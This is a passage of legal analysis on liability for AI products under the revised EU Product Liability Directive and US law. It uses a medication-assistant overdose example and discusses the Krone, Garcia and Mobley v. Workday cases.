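The leading case on harmful information began on 31 December 2016, when the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a herbal remedy for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, but the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. Before the ruling, Austrian and German lawyers disagreed about whether a publication's content could make it defective. According to Mondaq, some commentators thought it could, while others thought a publication could be defective only as an object,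 for instance because of a toxic cover.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took the narrower view in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20* (2021), usually called *Krone* after the publisher. It classed the newspaper's health advice as a service. According to the case note *Newspaper advice that causes damage is not covered by the Product Liability Directive*, the court regarded the advice as unrelated to the printed newspaper, which was only its medium. Courthouse News quotes the court's conclusion that inaccurate health advice about "the use of another physical item" does not make a newspaper defective. The publisher could still be liable under other rules, such as those on negligence.

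The developer will argue that the medication case is like *Krone*. In both cases the health advice had the right number but the wrong unit, it concerned a separate physical item (horseradish or a drug), and the reader chose to act on it. The legislators knew about *Krone* when they wrote that information is not a product. They included one kind of file, the digital manufacturing file, but only because it controls a machine such as a 3D printer without anyone having to read it and decide what to do. A dose that a patient reads and follows looks more like the content of an e-book than a printer file. It would also be odd if a publisher were not liable for a wrong dose in an e-book but a chatbot's developer were strictly liable for repeating it word for word.

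The patient will answer that the assistant itself malfunctioned, because it produced the wrong unit when it ran, whereas the newspaper's printing press did not change minutes into hours. Recital 13 supports covering software for the same reason, that it can cause damage "through its execution". The Directive also covers products that only inform. Recital 33 uses a smoke alarm, which only gives a warning, as its example of a product that can be defective because it fails to prevent damage. A service that supplies traffic data to a navigation system can be a component, although the data is information. The exclusion of information appears only in a recital, whereas Article 4 itself includes software.

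The patient has the better argument if the model made the mistake. A court could ask whether properly working software would have given the right dose when asked the same question with the same sources. If so, as with a faulty unit conversion, the fault is in the software. If the assistant accurately quoted a leaflet that was wrong, the fault is in the information. The test is harder to apply when the model learned the wrong dose from a bad textbook during training, because the developer chose the training data but did not write the error. It is also less decisive for a general chatbot, because it is harder to define what working properly means.

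No court has yet applied the revised directive to a chatbot. *Krone* interpreted the 1985 directive and concerned a printed newspaper. *Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with the result in *Krone* but not with all of its reasoning. National courts can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Until that court rules, the patient should frame her complaint around how the software processed her prescription.

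### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than EU or national law requires. The court looks at what the public may expect, so neither the patient's personal hopes nor the developer's efforts determine whether the product is defective. Unlike under the American risk-benefit test, the patient does not have to propose a better design that the developer could have used.

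The court must consider all the circumstances. Several of those listed in Article 7 bear directly on the medication assistant:

- The way the developer presents the product and the use it can reasonably foresee matter, including predictable carelessness. A developer that advertises a dosing tool must expect tired parents to use it at night.
- The needs of the intended users count. Under recital 30, products such as life-sustaining medical devices justify especially high expectations, and a tool that doses strong drugs is not far from that.
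- A product meant to prevent harm can be defective because it fails to do so. If the assistant should warn of overdoses and stays silent, the silence is enough.
- The court considers relevant safety requirements and any recall, although a recall does not by itself create a presumption of a defect.

Warnings protect the developer less under the directive than in Florida, where a patient who ignored a warning may lose her failure-to-warn claim. Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning such as "Confirm this dose with a pharmacist" may slightly lower the level of safety the public expects, and a court may reduce a patient's compensation if she was careless, but the warning does not excuse a thousandfold overdose.

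Article 7 also covers the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Suppose the assistant learns from its users' corrections and gradually picks up a mistake many of them make, confusing micrograms with milligrams. The developer cannot defend itself by pointing out that the model was accurate at launch. According to recital 32, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

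If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after launch, the court judges it by what the public could expect when the product left that control. A hosted model never leaves the manufacturer's control, so the court would presumably apply the expectations that exist when the patient is injured. If the model runs on a dispenser's chip and nobody can update it, the court applies the expectations at the date of sale. For a model launched in 2027 and an injury in 2030, the two dates are three years apart, and public expectations may change in that time. A later, better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

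The test still leaves open how many errors make a probabilistic product defective. If the assistant gives a dangerous dose once in five million answers, the developer can argue that no pharmacist is as reliable, while the patient can argue that people expect a dosing tool never to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Her argument seems stronger for gross errors, which simple software could catch, than for doses that doctors themselves might dispute. She may also benefit from another claimant's case. Under recital 30, a court can find a product defective without proof about the particular item if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. A model version is naturally comparable to a production series because all its users rely on the same weights.

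### Getting the developer's records

The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but most of the evidence is on the developer's servers. Under Article 9, once she has presented facts and evidence that make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. A saved conversation and a hospital report would probably be enough to make the claim plausible.

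Under recital 42, a defendant may have to create a new document by compiling or classifying its evidence, and the court can require it to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. The assistant's developer, for example, might have to produce a table of every unit-conversion test, with the failures marked, instead of a million lines of logs. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document or attends a hearing. The developer can also ask for evidence, such as the patient's record of what she typed.

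Article 9 applies to the defendant's evidence, and the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so a patient who sues only one firm may miss evidence held by another. If she sues only the deployer, it can disclose its instructions to the model and its complaint files, but it probably never had the developer's test results. She should also sue the developer if she has a claim against it.

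DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a position paper from the German chambers of industry and commerce, objected to the German bill's disclosure provisions on grounds of procedural fairness. The provisions would be a considerable change for German courts, which traditionally expect each side to produce its own evidence. But they are much narrower than American discovery, in which the parties can demand large quantities of documents from each other before trial.

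### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10 eases the patient's burden of proof without reversing it. A court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant failed to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

The standard example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An AI system that answers a clear question by recommending a thousandfold overdose comes close to that, but one that recommends a dose 30% too high does not, and an expert would have to explain why that dose was wrong.

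The presumption that arises from a broken safety rule depends on which rules apply to the product and when. A tool that calculates doses for individual patients will usually have to meet EU medical device law, while a general chatbot may not. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, adds duties for high-risk systems, including keeping logs. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 changed both the AI Act's obligations and their timetable. A patient can rely only on duties that applied to the product at the relevant time, so postponing a duty also delays when she can use it to raise the presumption.

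The Directive treats the assistant as a product whether it runs on a dispenser or is purely a website, but the form of supply can affect how easily the patient proves a defect. This is because the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, still separates products from services. DLA Piper's guide *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the decisive question is whether a firm makes software available on the market as a product or as a service. Suppose an attacker alters the assistant's answers through a security hole. If the assistant runs on a dispenser, the patient may be able to show a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act and so obtain the presumption. If it is purely a website, she may have to prove the defect another way.

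Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. An overdose injury after an excessive dose would qualify.

Article 10(4) applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The patient must also show that a defect or a causal link is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as an example of complexity and adds that she need not explain how the AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

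Suppose the developer reruns her question ten times and gets the right dose each time. Her expert finds other unit errors in the same version and puts the chance that the model, rather than her typing, caused the overdose at 60%. A court that normally demands near certainty would dismiss the claim. Under Article 10(4), 60% may be enough for the presumption, which would entitle her to the full €200,000 unless the developer rebuts it. The Directive does not set a percentage for "likely", and courts in different countries may well apply different thresholds.

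### The developer's defences

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that one of the exemptions in Article 11 applies, four of which are of general importance.

A company can avoid liability under the Directive by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This defence does not help a company that offers an AI assistant to the public.

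A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product was launched. This is a strong defence for a bicycle maker, which has no influence over the brakes after the sale. But the defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to maintain safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates, whether or not the manufacturer uses it. If a developer's March update introduces a dosing error, the developer cannot escape liability by arguing that the January version was sound.

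The Directive is a little unclear about missing updates. Recital 51 mainly discusses security patches and adds that the Directive creates no duty to provide updates, while Article 11 refers more broadly to updates "necessary to maintain safety". A developer that learns of the unit error and does nothing would struggle to rely on the narrower wording. If the developer sends a correction to the pill dispenser and the owner does not install it, the exception for missing updates should not apply.

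The developer may also prove that the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements, but the law must have compelled the defect itself. A certificate showing that the assistant passed a required test would not be enough.

The development-risk defence is the one most likely to cause argument. The developer is exempt if nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what this developer knew or could afford to find out. The relevant period also includes the time when the product was within the developer's control. If researchers publish a method in March 2028 for finding unit errors and the patient is injured in June, the developer of a hosted model will struggle to argue that the error was undiscoverable.

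A tester can discover a wrong dose without knowing which parameters produced it, so developers will have a weak defence if they argue only that nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer. They have a better argument when errors are rare. If the assistant makes the mistake once in a million dosing questions, a test with 10,000 random questions has about a 1% chance of finding it. With three million questions, the chance is about 95%. A software company can feasibly run three million automated questions, and the defence depends on what was discoverable, so the developer would probably lose. It would have a better chance if the error appeared only after a strange combination of words that no known method of testing would produce.

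Member states can withdraw this defence. Under Article 18, a country can keep existing rules that make firms liable even for undiscoverable defects if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg had such rules for products generally under the 1985 directive. A country can also introduce new rules of this kind, but they must be limited to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. It must notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion. A government could, for example, try to remove the defence for medical AI but keep it for office software. A developer could then be liable for an undiscoverable error in one country but not in another.

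### Which losses count

Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, and Article 6 limits the kinds of damage.

| Loss | Treatment under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Covered, including medical costs and lost income |
| Psychological harm | Covered if medically recognised |
| Damage to property used privately, or both privately and for work | Covered |
| Damage to property used only for work | Not covered |
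| Damage to the defective product itself | Not covered |
| Destroyed or corrupted private data | Covered, if it causes a material loss |
| Destroyed or corrupted data used for work, even partly | Not covered |
| Pure economic loss, discrimination or a privacy breach | Not enough on its own |

The patient's injury is the clearest case, but the amount she can recover still depends on where she lives. Suppose her €200,000 claim consists of €150,000 for treatment and lost earnings and €50,000 for pain and suffering. Every member state must ensure full compensation for the material loss, calculated under its own rules, but compensation for pain and suffering only as far as its national law already provides it. Her health insurer may also bring part of the claim, because Article 5 lets a body that has taken over the injured person's rights sue in her place. In countries where insurers pay most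 hospital bills, they may become the most frequent claimants.

The psychological harm alleged in the American suits over chatbot dependency and suicide would count as recognised damage under the Directive if a doctor had certified a serious condition, but the families would still have to prove a defect. Distress alone after an upsetting conversation would not count.

The rules on claiming for lost data are stricter than those for damaged property. If a faulty AI assistant ruins a laptop that a nurse uses both at home and at work, and wipes its files, she can claim for the laptop but not for the files she uses at work. She also cannot claim for private files that she can restore from a backup at no cost. Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software developer's guide, that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears, so small claims become possible.

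The excluded losses include some of the best-known harms from AI. If a bank's model rejects loan applicants because of their ethnicity, or a chatbot reveals a patient's diagnosis to a stranger, the Directive gives no compensation for that alone, though discrimination or data protection law may. The pharmacy that loses a week's sales while the assistant is offline cannot claim under the Directive either, both because the loss is purely economic and because the claimant is usually a company.

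### The start date and later updates

The revised directive originally covered products that firms placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products from before that date. A product first sold on 9 December itself therefore seemed to fall under neither. A correction of 7 May 2026 removed the gap by changing the cut-off to 8 December, although a summary on the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* page still shows the old date.

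If a product from November 2026 injures the patient in 2028, the old rules still apply, because the date of the injury does not matter. She has no statutory right to disclosure under Article 9, cannot rely on Article 10, and faces the old dispute over whether software is a product.

EU product law looks at each item separately, so a pill dispenser made in October 2026 and first supplied in January 2027 comes under the revised Directive. A hosted assistant is harder to date because it has no separate items. If it launched in October 2026 and a patient opened an account in 2028, the developer will argue that it placed one product on the market in 2026. The patient can argue that each new subscription is a fresh supply, but the Directive defines placing on the market as the *first* time a firm makes the product available, which favours the developer.

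An update may help a claimant because, under recital 40, a substantial modification through an update or continuous learning makes the product count as newly available at the time of the change. Where product safety law does not set its own threshold, a change counts as substantial under Article 4 only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

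Suppose the October 2026 version only reminded patients to take their pills, and a February 2027 update started recommending doses. The update changes the product's purpose and creates a new hazard, so the new rules should apply. A faster version with the same functions would stay under the old rules. A complete replacement of the model lies between these cases. It changes the performance, but if the new model makes fewer errors of every kind, the developer can argue that the risk did not rise. The patient can reply that a different model is a new product, not an update.

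This gives developers a reason to launch early and to describe many future changes in their first risk assessment. The advantage should fade as they replace products, and firms can still be liable for products that stay under the old rules. Under the new rules, claims normally expire ten years after launch, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new period. Within that period, the patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible.

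### Germany on time, Austria late

Member states had to adopt their national laws by 9 December 2026. Germany responded with the government bill in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In an expert opinion for the parliament's legal committee, Wagner explained that the bill would completely replace the existing product liability act, just as the Directive replaces its predecessor. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that the parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from that week, confirms that the parliament passed the law. According to Januschewsky, it was published in the federal law gazette on 27 October.

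Austria's justice ministry sent a draft law to parliament on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November. Januschewsky found no government bill on the parliament's website as of 4 December. The draft has the same start date as the Directive, but it has no legal force until parliament adopts it.

The delay could leave a patient in Vienna worse off than one in Munich with the same app and the same injury, who could rely on the German act. A directive does not create obligations between private parties, so the Vienna patient cannot rely directly on Article 10 against the developer. Austrian judges must interpret their existing law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows. They could probably treat software as a movable thing, but might find it much harder to read a new disclosure duty into an old statute. If she loses money because Austria was late, she may have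 a claim against the state, but that is a slower and less certain way to recover €200,000.

### The abandoned directive on fault

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the new product liability rules together with a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which concerned claims that depend on fault. The second law would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let them presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output or failure to produce one. A claimant would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused the damage.

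Member states and the Parliament did not agree on the proposed AI Liability Directive. In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The withdrawal left a gap that prompted calls in 2026 for a new EU liability act.

Claims outside the Directive depend on national law, which varies widely. Article 2 leaves in place national rules on contracts and on liability for grounds other than a defect. French law has a general rule that a person at fault must compensate the damage, which can include pure economic loss. The main German provision protects listed interests such as health and property, so a pharmacy that had only lost sales would usually need a contract claim. German courts help some injured claimants through a rule they developed in the 1960s, which requires a manufacturer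 to prove that it was not at fault for a defect.

These national rules would also apply to the patient's case if a court followed the *Krone* reading and treated her wrong dose as information. She would then usually have to prove that the developer was careless, and her access to its test records would depend on her country's procedural rules.

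## Dividing responsibility when one firm's model runs inside another firm's product

The patient in the medication case used the deployer's app, but the wrong dose came from the developer's model. If only the deployer is liable, it owes her €200,000 but has only €50,000. If the developer is liable too, she may be able to collect the whole sum from it. European and American law divide responsibility between the two firms differently.

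### The firms on the European list

Article 8 of the European Union's Directive lists the manufacturer of the defective product first among the parties that can be liable. A firm is a manufacturer if it develops or produces the product, has someone else design or make it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name or trademark on it. The deployer almost always meets this definition. Even a pharmacy chain that buys a finished assistant from a software house and only adds its own logo is a manufacturer. The software house is also a manufacturer because it developed the product.

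The rule on trademarks can also affect the model's developer. Recital 36 of the European Union's text extends it to a firm that authorises someone else to use its name, because the name gives the impression that the firm took part in production or accepts responsibility. If the developer's logo dominates the app's start screen, the patient can argue that the developer presented itself as the maker of the whole assistant. If that argument succeeds, the developer would lose a defence that only component makers have. Small print naming the model is weaker evidence, since it identifies the maker of only one part.

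The next party that can be liable is the manufacturer of a defective component, and components include related services. A model on a pill dispenser's chip is clearly a component. A model behind an API also qualifies, either as software or as a related service, because the app connects to it and cannot answer without it, even if the model runs on another continent. The examples in recital 17 include a health-monitoring service that relies on a device's sensors, which is similar to a dosing model that serves a dispenser.

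To hold the developer liable as a component maker, the patient must show that the model was defective and that it made the assistant defective. The assistant's manufacturer must also have had control over the connection between the two, as a deployer does when it builds the model into its own app. The deployer remains liable alongside the developer, even for damage that the component caused, so it cannot escape liability by proving that it only passed on the developer's answer.

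The patient's easiest claim is against the deployer, which cannot pay. If its assistant recommends a thousandfold overdose, the court can presume from the obvious malfunction that the assistant was defective. That presumption does not clearly extend to the model inside the assistant, because the overdose could have come from the deployer's instructions or drug database. This is another reason for the patient to sue both firms from the start.

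### A European app that calls an American API

When the maker of a product or component is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against its importer and its authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a firm that handles storage, packing or dispatch. *EU Revised Product Liability Directive 2024*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes this order as a cascade meant to ensure that an injured person can always find a liable firm in the EU.

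The cascade works well for a dispenser that arrives by ship but badly for a request sent from an app in Munich to a server in Virginia. The importer is whoever "places a product from a third country on the Union market", meaning whoever first supplies it there commercially. On one reading, the American developer does this when it sells API access to the Munich deployer, so there is no importer. On another, the deployer is the importer, because it is the first to offer the model to the public in the EU.

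The Directive does not deal with API access specifically, but its wording favours the reading in which there is no importer. Supply includes supply for use in the course of business, and the deployer buys access to use the model in its app. The answer makes little difference to this patient, because the deployer is already liable and cannot pay, whether or not it is also the importer.

Importer liability matters much more if a European company resells access to an American model. A large cloud provider in Ireland that offers the model to European customers under its own contract may be the first supplier in the EU, and therefore the importer of the component. It could probably pay €200,000 in damages. A developer can therefore add or remove a solvent defendant by changing which company signs the contract, even though the model, the server and the risk stay the same.

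The authorised representative is a person or firm in the EU that holds the manufacturer's written mandate for specified tasks. The AI Act requires most non-European providers of general-purpose models to appoint one for regulatory purposes. The Directive's definition is broad enough for the patient to argue that this representative is liable for a defective model, although its mandate may cover little more than paperwork and its assets may be small. The patient can't claim against a fulfilment service provider when the model is supplied through an API, because nobody stores or ships goods.

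If the patient cannot identify a liable firm in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online platform, such as an app store, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, provides the product.

The developer remains liable wherever it is based. But the patient may have to take a German judgment to an American court to collect the money, and she may settle for much less to avoid that expense.

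### What counts as the manufacturer's control

A manufacturer has control over a component when it adds the component itself, or when it authorises or consents to another firm adding, supplying or updating it. The ability to supply updates also counts as control.

Under Recital 18, a manufacturer consents if it lets another firm send updates to its appliance, or if it presents another firm's service as part of its own product. It does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. If a manufacturer advertises AI dosing advice on a dispenser's box, the model behind that advice is therefore part of the dispenser, whoever runs it. If the dispenser only has an open data port, and the patient uses it to connect a chatbot she already subscribes to, the manufacturer is not liable for the chatbot's mistakes. She can still claim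 against the chatbot's developer, because the chatbot is a product in its own right.

A device maker cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the customer to install the software. Recital 50 gives the example of a television advertised with a video application that the buyer must download from another company's website. The television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the application, together with the application's maker. The same reasoning would apply to a dispenser that the patient has to pair with a named AI app before it gives any advice.

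Control also determines who bears the risk of an update that the deployer never saw. Many apps automatically use the newest version of a model. If the developer releases a version that confuses micrograms with milligrams, the deployer's app becomes dangerous without any change to its own code. The deployer is still liable, because it consented to the supply of updates and cannot rely on the defence that the defect arose after launch. It can reduce the risk by using a specific version and testing each new one before switching, although developers eventually retire old versions.

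Internet access is not a related service, so a dispenser's manufacturer is not liable for a network failure itself, but it does have to design the dispenser to handle one. A dispenser that loses its connection and repeats yesterday's dose could be defective, while one that stops and sounds an alarm probably would not be.

### Joint liability and the component maker's defence

When both firms are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full €200,000 from either under Article 12. The firm that pays can seek recourse from the other under Article 14 and national law, subject to any limit in their contract. Under Article 13, neither firm can reduce what it owes her by blaming an outsider, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in the app. A court can reduce her compensation only for her own fault or that of someone she is responsible for. Recital 55 gives the example of a person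 who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

The developer's most useful defence is in Article 11(1)(f). A component maker is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to that product's design or to the manufacturer's instructions to the component maker. In a simple case involving a physical part, a car maker orders brake pads that are too thin, the supplier delivers exactly what it ordered, and the car maker is liable rather than the supplier.

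For a hosted model, the system prompt is the nearest thing to an order. The deployer writes this text, and the app sends it to the model with every question. A deployer might tell the model to state all doses in milligrams and never ask for clarification, but supply a drug list written in micrograms. Any resulting overdose would follow from the deployer's own text. The defence covers both instructions to the developer and the design of the app, so it covers the prompt whichever way lawyers classify it.

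A developer that hosts the model can also use the defence, even if it could have noticed the bad prompt. The exception for software within the manufacturer's control limits only the defence about when the defect arose. In practice, hosting helps the developer because its logs contain the prompt it needs as proof. A developer whose model runs on a dispenser's chip may have to get that evidence from the device maker.

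Many errors will have two causes. For example, a model might confuse units once in a million answers, and a careless prompt in the app might raise the rate to once in a thousand. The Directive has no rule for how much of the defect must come from the app's design before the model's developer escapes liability. If the model would have been defective by itself, the better result is to keep both firms liable and let them divide the loss through recourse. Otherwise the patient would lose her claim against the solvent firm because the other firm was also careless.

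### Prompts, fine-tuning and added tools

Deployers rarely use a model exactly as supplied. Article 8(2) treats a firm as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. As with updates, a modification is generally substantial if it makes an unforeseen change to the product's performance, purpose or type and also alters the hazard or increases the risk.

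The deployer in the medication case is already the manufacturer of its own app, so this rule adds little to its liability. The patient needs to know whether the developer is still responsible for the model after the deployer has changed it.

A system prompt that sets the assistant's tone or language falls well below the threshold. A prompt that turns a general chatbot into a dosing tool changes its purpose and adds a serious hazard, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on what the developer foresaw. A developer that listed medical uses in its risk assessment can hardly claim that this one was unforeseen. One that ignored medicine, or banned it in its terms of use, has a better argument that the deployer created a new product. This gives developers an incentive to consider fewer uses. A court could limit that incentive by asking whether the developer enforced its ban, for instance by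 cutting off customers who broke it, and by noting that defectiveness depends on reasonably foreseeable use, whatever the terms of use permit.

Fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour more deeply and less predictably. Training on pharmacy records might improve its answers about drugs but make it less likely to prompt users for a child's weight. Such a change could well be a substantial modification. But if the deployer fine-tunes through the developer's API, the developer runs the training on its own servers, charges for it and hosts the result. The developer then looks to have consented to the modification, rather than merely made it technically possible, so the modified model would remain within its control. The developer could not then defend itself by proving that the original model was safe at launch.

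If the deployer instead holds its own copy of the model, for example on the dispenser's chip, and fine-tunes it without the developer's involvement, the deployer becomes the manufacturer of the modified model. Article 11(1)(g) excuses the deployer if it proves that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. A neural network hardly has parts in the sense that a dispenser does, because one round of training can shift its answers on unrelated subjects. The most practical proof would be to put the patient's question to the original and modified models many times and compare how often each makes the error.

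A deployer most clearly creates a new hazard when it gives the model added tools. If it lets the model operate a pill dispenser's motor, a wrong figure from the model causes the machine to dispense the wrong pill without anyone reading the figure. Whether a court called this modifying the model or building a new product around it, the deployer's choice removed the last human check, and the developer would have a strong defence based on the product's design.

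The AI Act's rules on firms that modify AI systems help answer some of these questions. As adopted in 2024, the Act makes a firm the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes so. Turning a general chatbot into a regulated medical device could meet the last condition. Where product safety law such as the AI Act sets a threshold for substantial modification, the Product Liability Directive uses that threshold.

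The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models are less useful for compensation claims. They suggest that a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For an original that took 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold is over 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 100 million words or word fragments takes roughly 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>, some 50,000 times less. Yet fine-tuning on that scale could undo the training that keeps a model from recommending dangerous doses. The threshold may be a sensible way to allocate regulatory paperwork, but a court deciding who pays has to consider risk, which the threshold does not measure.

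### The American rule on component makers

American courts start from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third)* on products liability, at least where they accept that software is a product. Under that section, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable for a sound component if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. In *Garcia*, the Middle District of Florida took this rule from a 2002 Florida decision.

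Article 8 has no direct counterpart to the participation rule. Under the Directive, a developer that supplies a sound model but helps design a dangerous app is not liable as a component maker, though the patient could argue that helping to develop the app makes the developer one of its manufacturers. In the United States, she can base her claim directly on the developer's help with the design.

*Garcia* shows how far a court may take this at an early stage of a case. According to the complaint, the founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google refused to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to start the company. Google became the company's cloud partner in May 2023, and in August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal for a licence to the company's model and rehired the founders.

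The court held that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. It compared this to a generic drug case, in which the original drug's makers had not supplied a component just because the generic manufacturer copied their label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app's underlying model was first built at Google. The court found those allegations sufficient for a claim against Google as a component maker.

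On substantial participation, the court relied on the allegation that the product would not exist without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. This is the more doubtful part of the ruling. The court cited a 2006 decision in which a company had not substantially participated in integrating car seats into Saturn's cars, even though it had designed the seats with Saturn. Supplying processors seems further removed from designing a chatbot than designing a seat is from designing a car. If supplying computing power were enough, every cloud host with an important AI customer would risk liability.

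Google denied the whole account. Its spokesperson said the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit*, 2025). The case settled before anyone had to prove either version.

Garcia's other theory was that Google aided and abetted the wrong, a claim that requires actual knowledge and substantial assistance. The court inferred possible knowledge from research by Google employees on the dangers of its models. On assistance, the court distinguished services that anyone can use, such as an ordinary Twitter account, from those that Google offered only to sophisticated customers and tailored to Character Technologies' needs.

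Under these distinctions, an API developer's liability depends partly on how closely it works with the deployer. A deployer that signs up online and follows the public documentation receives much the same service as every other customer. If the developer sends engineers to write the dosing prompt and choose the safety limits, the patient has a good argument that the developer substantially participated. That risk could discourage developers from giving help that might have prevented the overdose. The knowledge test has a similar drawback, since a developer that studies its model's dosing errors also creates evidence that it knew about them. A developer that found the errors, corrected them and warned its customers would still be in a far better position than one that found them and did nothing.

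### Software as the deployer's agent in Mobley v. Workday

A job applicant has found another way to sue the company whose software works inside other firms' businesses. Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that used its screening software. Mobley, an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with those employers. Every application was rejected, one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he submitted it.

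In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that discrimination law applied to employers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defence at the pleading stage. Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. The court held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates, even if software performs that function.

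Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically black college, and the employers do not know it does this. Workday's lawyer conceded that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless the employers knew. The judge concluded that, without agency liability, apparently nobody would be liable. But she said an employer that sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet does not make the spreadsheet's vendor its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

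The medication case has a similar gap. The deployer can say it did not know about the unit error, and the developer can say it only supplied software. The court in *Mobley* closed the gap by relying on the word "agent" in the discrimination statutes, but an injured patient has no such statute. She can borrow the court's reasoning that a task is no less important when software does it, but she still needs a claim in negligence or product liability.

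The theory also fits specialised vendors better than developers of general-purpose models. Workday offered its tools for screening applicants. If a hiring vendor builds its tool on another company's model, the employers have delegated the screening to the vendor, and the model's developer may not even know about it. A developer whose model ranks candidates is closer to Workday's position than one whose model only summarises their CVs, but in both cases a plaintiff would have to stretch the idea of delegation.

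Later rulings have mostly favoured the applicants. In May 2025, the court provisionally let people with age discrimination claims join the suit as a group. Workday had objected that its tools could affect applicants differently at each employer, but the court treated the use of its AI recommendation system as a single policy, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. In June 2026, Judge Lin allowed even people outside California who had applied for jobs elsewhere to bring claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lawyers on Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire* point out that she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customer was, because an agent can be directly liable for its own conduct.

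The next decision will test how well this approach works when customers differ. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November, in which Workday opposes a class action and asks the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

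If Workday wins on this point, each applicant may have to prove what the software did at each employer. Patients who used different apps built on one model would have much the same problem, because each deployer has its own prompt and settings, and perhaps its own version of the model.

### The medication case with two different faults

In both versions of the case below, the deployer's app sends the patient's question to the developer's API, and the answer gives a dose a thousand times too high. The patient's expert then repeats the question 1,000 times.

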